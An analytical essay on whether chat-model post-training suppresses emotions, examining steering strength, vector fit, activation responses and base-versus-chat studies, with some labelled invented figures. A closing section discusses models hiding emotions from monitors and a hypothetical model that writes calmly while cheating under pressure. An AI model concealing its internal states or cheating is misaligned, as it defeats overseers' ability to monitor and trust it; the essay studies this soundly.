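A chat model's loss of coherence under steering is not by itself evidence that it suppresses emotions, because base models lose coherence too. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B had no assistant training that could suppress its emotions, but steering it at a strength of 0.05 raised its perplexity 125-fold, to a higher level than the chat version reached.

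## What steering strength reveals about suppression

If a chat model needs a stronger push than its base model before it writes sadly, it is tempting to conclude that post-training suppressed the sadness. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The chat model needs a higher steering strength than the base model to reach the same emotional tone.
2. The same strength is an equally large push in both models.
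3. The vector fits both models equally well.
4. More strength produces more of the same emotion.
5. Therefore, post-training suppresses the expression of that emotion.

A researcher can observe the difference in strength directly. The next three statements are assumptions, and there are reasons to doubt each. There is also an unstated assumption that the chat model is harder to steer towards emotions in particular, not harder to steer in general.

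### Splitting a twofold gap

These invented results show how much of a gap a poorly fitting vector can explain. Each figure is the steering strength at which half of the replies sound sad.

| | Base-derived vector | Chat-derived vector |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.04 | Not tested |
| Chat model | 0.08 | 0.05 |

With the base-derived vector, the chat model needs twice the strength that the base model does. With its own vector it needs only 0.05, so most of the gap comes from the vector:

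$$\frac{0.08}{0.04}=\frac{0.08}{0.05}\times\frac{0.05}{0.04}=1.6\times1.25$$

The factor of 1.6 comes from using a vector that fits the chat model badly. The factor of 1.25 remains even when each model gets its own vector, and only this part could be resistance from post-training. A researcher who didn't test the chat-derived vector would have reported the full twofold difference as suppression.

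The cosine between the two vectors can be used to check whether the angle between them explains the factor of 1.6. If the base-derived vector works only through its component along the chat-derived vector, a factor of 1.6 implies a cosine of about 0.63. If the measured cosine were 0.95, the angle would explain a factor of only 1.05, and the researcher would need another explanation for why the vector works badly in the chat model.

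A remaining factor of 1.25 is also hard to measure. If the researcher doubles the strength at each step, the sweep goes from 0.04 to 0.08 and skips 0.05. Even with finer steps, an error of 15 percent in each of the two strengths would put the true factor anywhere between 0.92 and 1.69.

The split also assumes that each vector is equally good in its own model. To test this, the researcher can fill in the empty cell by adding the chat-derived vector to the base model. Suppose this takes a strength of 0.10. Each vector has now been in both models, so its quality cancels out:

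$$\text{resistance}=\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times0.05}{0.04\times0.10}}=1$$

In this case there is no resistance. The chat-derived vector is just weaker, and requires 1.25 times the strength of the base-derived one, both when each is used in the model it came from and when the two are swapped. Using either vector in the other model doubles the strength required.

This calculation assumes that vectors lose as much of their effect when moved from base to chat as from chat to base, which may be wrong. The reasoning vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained transferred less well from chat to base. If the same is true of emotion vectors, the calculation will underestimate the chat model's resistance.

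### Units and internal response

Post-training can change the length of the residual stream, so the same strength, as a fraction of the average length, can add vectors of different lengths in the base and chat models. Suppose the average length at the steered layer is 200 in the base model and 250 in the chat model. A strength of 0.04 in the base model then adds a vector of length 8, and a strength of 0.05 in the chat model adds one of length 12.5. The remaining factor is 1.25 if we compare the fractions and 1.56 if we compare the vector lengths. The fraction is probably the better measure because most current models rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, but both are worth reporting.

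Jeong compared how base and chat models respond to emotion vectors at steering strengths of 0.02 to 0.03. The response is how far steering shifts the activations along the vector. Each cell gives the base model's figure first.

| Model | Calm | Hostile | Happy | Desperate | Against calm | Mean ratio, chat to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 67, 70 | 72, 100 | 136, 173 | 115, 137 | −126, −142 | 1.21 |
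| Llama 3.2 3B | 17, 19 | 18, 22 | 16, 23 | 32, 49 | −20, −28 | 1.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 423, 438 | 549, 563 | 528, 533 | 879, 876 | −579, −573 | 1.01 |

These ratios measure activations, not text. The chat models of Gemma and Llama responded more than their base models, and Qwen's responded equally, which would be evidence against suppression if the ratios measured emotional expression. Part of each measured response is also the added vector itself, which lies along the direction being measured. If the chat model's residual stream is 1.2 times as long as the base model's, the same strength adds a vector 1.2 times as long. This part of the response then grows by the same factor, even if chat training hasn't changed how the rest of the model processes the vector.

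The averages also hide large differences between emotions. In Llama, the response to "calm" was 12 percent higher in the chat model, and the response to "desperate" was 53 percent higher. In Gemma 3 1B, for which Jeong gives no average, the response to "calm" doubled while the response to "happy" fell by more than 40 percent. That model is extremely anisotropic, so its figures are weak evidence about emotion.

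The measurement is more useful as a control. Suppose steering moves the activations equally far along the sadness vector in both models, relative to the norm of the residual stream, but only the base model writes sadly. Then whatever keeps the chat model from writing sadly acts after the point of measurement.

### How emotion grows with strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what steering should do to next-token probabilities in a simplified model, where a concept is just a set of words. They then tested the predictions on eleven language models. In the simplified model, a word *z* with unsteered probability $p_0(z)$ has the probability

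$$p_s(z)=\frac{p_0(z)\,e^{sM(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p_0(z')\,e^{sM(z')}}$$

at strength *s*, which here is a multiple of the vector and not a fraction of the residual stream. *M* is the average log-probability of the word after texts that express the concept, minus its average after texts that don't.

Suppose a model is choosing between "quiet", "sad" and "grief", with *M* equal to 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength | "quiet" | "sad" | "grief" | "sad" or "grief" |
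|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 14% | 1% | 15% |
| 1 | 65% | 29% | 6% | 35% |
| 2 | 35% | 43% | 22% | 65% |
| 3 | 11% | 37% | 52% | 89% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% | 78% | 98% |

As steering strength increases, the combined share of the sad words keeps growing along an S-shaped curve, but the share of "sad" peaks at a strength of around 2 and then falls as that of "grief" rises. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words rise and then fall in this way, and that words outside the concept peak earlier than words within it. The peak also shifts with the prompt. A researcher who counted individual words could therefore see an effect shrink while the text was becoming sadder. This is a reason to compare models on the same prompts, by the overall tone of their replies.

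The S-shape also means that the required strength depends on where a model starts. If *p* is the share of replies that sound sad, a simple version of the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+ks$$

where *a* sets the share without steering and *k* is the sensitivity to the vector. Suppose 10 percent of the base model's replies sound sad without steering and only 2 percent of the chat model's do, and that *k* is 55 in both. Half of the replies will then sound sad at a strength of 0.04 in the base model and about 0.07 in the chat model. The chat model needs almost 1.8 times the strength, yet it responds to the vector exactly as the base model does.

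A gap like this is still suppression in the sense of less emotional output, but the researcher could have seen it by comparing the unsteered replies. Steering can add an estimate of *k*. A lower *k* in the chat model, measured with a vector that fits, would mean its later layers produce less sadness from the same push. The researcher should therefore fit the whole curve for each model instead of comparing two thresholds.

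The real curve may be much steeper than this one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* gradually increased the strength of a vector for switching from one tool to another. The activations changed smoothly, but the model's choice of tool flipped at a single point, which varied by model and tool pair. If emotional replies flip in the same way, a threshold locates the flip precisely but reveals little about how much the models differ on either side of it.

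A more basic objection to treating strength as an amount of emotion is that changing a vector's strength can change which behaviour it produces. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model for four tasks at four different strengths. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment, but at another strength the same vector produces behaviour unrelated to sentiment. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third.

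Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so an emotion vector made by averaging activations may not behave the same way. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that nobody has defined what would make a vector natural. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the result outright, but it doesn't establish how often the effect of an averaged vector changes with steering strength, which is the figure this experiment needs.

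There is some evidence from Sonnet 4.5, using averaged vectors, that the direction of a vector's effect can depend on steering strength. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid", it became harsher with users, but it flattered them more at some strengths and less at others. So if a base model sounds sad at 0.04 and the chat model only at 0.08, the judge should name the emotion at both strengths and at those in between. If the chat model sounds frightened at 0.06 and sad at 0.08, the two thresholds do not measure the same thing.

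### Steering towards things other than emotion

Chat models may be easier to steer in general. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered base and chat models to do simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. Each vector was the model's average activation after worked examples of the task, minus its average without examples. Under steering, the chat version was more accurate than the base version by 21 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 9 in Gemma 2 9B and 7 in Mistral 7B.

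Steering also worked best on tasks that models already did fairly well without it, so part of the chat models' advantage may be greater skill at the tasks. But the tool-calling study found a similar advantage for chat models, which was smallest at 27 billion parameters, where the base model sometimes did as well. Neither study compared the steering strengths that chat and base models need, but the results suggest that we shouldn't expect those strengths to be equal even when post-training has suppressed nothing.

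The control vectors for non-emotional concepts can be used to correct for this. Suppose that, after allowing for fit, steering toward sadness takes 1.25 times as much strength in the chat model as in the base model, but steering toward concepts such as "indoors" takes only 0.8 times as much. Relative to these controls, the chat model's resistance to sadness is 1.25/0.8, or about 1.56.

Chat models can also resist steering unrelated to emotion. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered chat models towards subjects unrelated to the user's question. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions, it began to write about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a better answer while the steering was still on. The model recovered this way in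 3.8 percent of steered replies and never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

Four smaller chat models recovered in fewer than 1 percent of their replies, but McKenzie and colleagues counted only recoveries explicitly acknowledged in the reply. A chat model steered towards sadness while explaining how to descale a kettle might still drop the sadness because it is irrelevant to the task. This would raise the required steering strength even without any training against emotion. The effect should be weaker when the subject is already sad, so a gap in required strength that appears only on neutral tasks is poor evidence of emotional suppression.

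The same study's vectors could serve as controls. For the three Gemma 2 chat models, the directions came from sparse autoencoders trained on the base versions. Directions from a base model can therefore pull a Gemma chat model off its subject, at least for concrete topics. The strength needed varied so much between directions that McKenzie and colleagues had to set it separately for each, so a single control vector would not be enough.

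### Sonnet 4.5 before and after

Steering cannot show which emotions a chat model represents when it is not being steered. The best evidence on this is Sofroniew and colleagues' comparison of the base and post-trained versions of Sonnet 4.5. The overall pattern of activations stayed similar, and post-training shifted it in much the same way on neutral and challenging prompts.

Post-training most clearly raised "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad". It lowered "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". This pattern is closer to a split between quiet and outward emotions than to a general suppression of emotion, which should have lowered the first group too. The emotions that fell include both pleasant and unpleasant ones.

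When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version wrote that it was "flattered", while the post-trained version wrote that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The activations changed in the same direction. On this prompt, post-training lowered those for "jubilant" and "ecstatic" and raised those for "uneasy" and "troubled". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training pushed the assistant away from both flattery and defensive hostility. If so, post-training suppressed exuberance as part of a change in temperament that also made the assistant gloomier.

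One reason for caution is that the comparison depends on the directions having kept their meaning. If post-training moved the direction for "playful", the vector would fit one version of the model worse than the other, and the mismatch could look like a change in activation.

Two versions of a model can also agree closely for reasons unrelated to emotion. Hollowell made a similar comparison in Gemma 2 with 500 neutral dialogues, and the two versions correlated above 0.99 at all three sizes. Much of this came from each model's average activation, which is present regardless of the text. With the average removed, the correlation was 0.95 in the 27B model, 0.83 in the 2B model and −0.12 in the 9B model, where a few highly variable dimensions caused the disagreement. Nobody has published the same correction for Sonnet.

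Post-training also changed Gemma's emotions differently from Claude's. In the 27B model, it lowered "nostalgic", "regretful", "guilty" and "reflective" and raised "resigned", "docile", "indifferent" and "anxious", whereas "reflective" was among the emotions that rose most in Sonnet. Hollowell found at most a weak relation between the changes in Gemma and those in Claude, and the changes in the 27B model correlated at only about 0.2 with those in the smaller Gemmas. The comparison with Claude is loose because Hollowell used different prompts and a different position in the text, but it doesn't support the idea that post-training flattens emotion in the same way in every model.

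### Distress in three model families

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, measured emotional output in base and chat models directly. They took frustrated replies that Gemma 3 27B had written after a user kept rejecting its answers. They cut each reply short and had Claude rephrase it to make the style less typical of Gemma. The base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 32B then continued the same openings, and a judge model rated the frustration in each continuation from 0 to 10.

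The three base models expressed similar amounts of frustration. Post-training raised it in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening was still neutral, 6 percent of the continuations by Gemma's chat model scored 5 or more for frustration, compared with 2 percent for its base model and none for the chat models of Qwen and OLMo.

Whether post-training suppresses distress depends on the model, and the steering experiment should show the same differences. With a frustration vector, the chat model should need stronger steering than the base model in Qwen and OLMo, and weaker steering in Gemma. If Gemma's chat model also needed stronger steering, even though it expresses more frustration when unsteered, the required strength would be a bad measure of suppression. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* found that a smaller Qwen chat model responded weakly to anger and sadness vectors, which fits the result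 for Qwen, though the study had no base model for comparison.

### Surface change and concealment

Jeong holds that post-training changes a model's surface behaviour and leaves the underlying representation intact. The evidence is that post-training made the emotion vectors from Llama's own writing more distinct but had much less effect on the vectors from prepared texts. In Mistral, neither kind changed much. An intact representation is compatible with both the blocking account and the character account.

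The change may also happen deeper in the network than "surface" suggests. Soligo and colleagues used preference optimisation to train Gemma's chat model on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles. The share of highly frustrated replies across their tests fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. Training adapters on layers 30 to 35 alone, in the middle of the network, worked nearly as well as training them on every layer, but training them only from layer 40 onwards had little effect. Gemma's original post-training may have worked differently, but in this case calmer output required changes well before the last layers.

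Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express emotion may teach it to hide emotion instead, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. If they are right, a chat model that sounds calm would be harder to monitor than an openly distressed one, because its text would no longer show what was driving its behaviour.

Soligo and colleagues tested whether the calmer Gemma was concealing negative emotion and found evidence that it was not. Signs of negative emotion in the middle layers fell along with the frustration in the text, even when the model was processing highly frustrated replies. The model could still write such replies. When the researchers had it continue from a point late in a breakdown, 38 percent of its continuations were highly frustrated, about as many as from the base model. The training seems to have made distress much less likely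 to begin without removing what the model does once it has begun, which is closer to a change of character than to erasing the behavior or hiding the emotion.

One mild case of this kind cannot rule out concealment elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues think that Gemma may not be able to manage its output strategically, and that hidden emotions could become more of a concern in more capable models. In Sonnet 4.5, the "angry" vector was active while the model calmly refused to help design products that would addict children. The model could have been keeping an emotion out of the text, but the vector may equally have responded to how outrageous the request was. Ferrara's chat models failed to name injected pain, but that does not establish concealment either.

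### Results that would tell the accounts apart

The required strength is informative when researchers combine it with the activations and text of the unsteered models. For sadness, each account predicts a different set of results.

| Account | Sadness representation in the unsteered chat model after bad news | Unsteered text | Steering with a vector that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | No vector or classifier can find it reliably | Flat | No sadness at any coherent strength |
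| Blocking | About as active as in the base model | Flatter than the base model's | Needs more strength than the base model and than control concepts |
| Changed character | More or less active than in the base model | Changes in the same direction as the activation | Works with normal sensitivity |

The available evidence on Sonnet's shift fits the last row, because activations and replies moved together, but nobody has tested Sonnet's sensitivity to steering before and after post-training. The frustration results for Qwen and OLMo cover only the column for unsteered text, and either blocking or a changed character would produce those results. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher would have to measure how active the frustration vector is in the base and chat versions as each continues the same opening.

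Different accounts can also be true of different emotions in the same model. Post-training might block anger, leave sadness unchanged, and make exuberance rarer by changing the assistant's temperament. An average over all emotions would hide these differences, so results should be reported separately for each emotion.

The researcher can also ask the chat model to answer as a widow in a play and measure its sensitivity to the sadness vector again. If the model responds weakly as the assistant but normally as the widow, its later layers can still turn the vector into sad text, and the resistance is specific to the assistant role. If it responds equally weakly in both roles but normally to vectors for control concepts, post-training has probably weakened the vector's effect on the model's text in general.

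Showing that a model conceals an emotion takes more evidence than showing that it blocks one, because a blocked emotion might have no effect on anything. The researcher would need to find the emotion active in the unsteered model while its text stays calm, and then show that the emotion changes what the model does. For example, if a chat model under pressure writes calmly but cheats, and subtracting the "desperate" vector stops the cheating, then desperation was affecting its conduct without appearing in its words. Running the same test on the base model would show whether post-training had created this difference between words and conduct.
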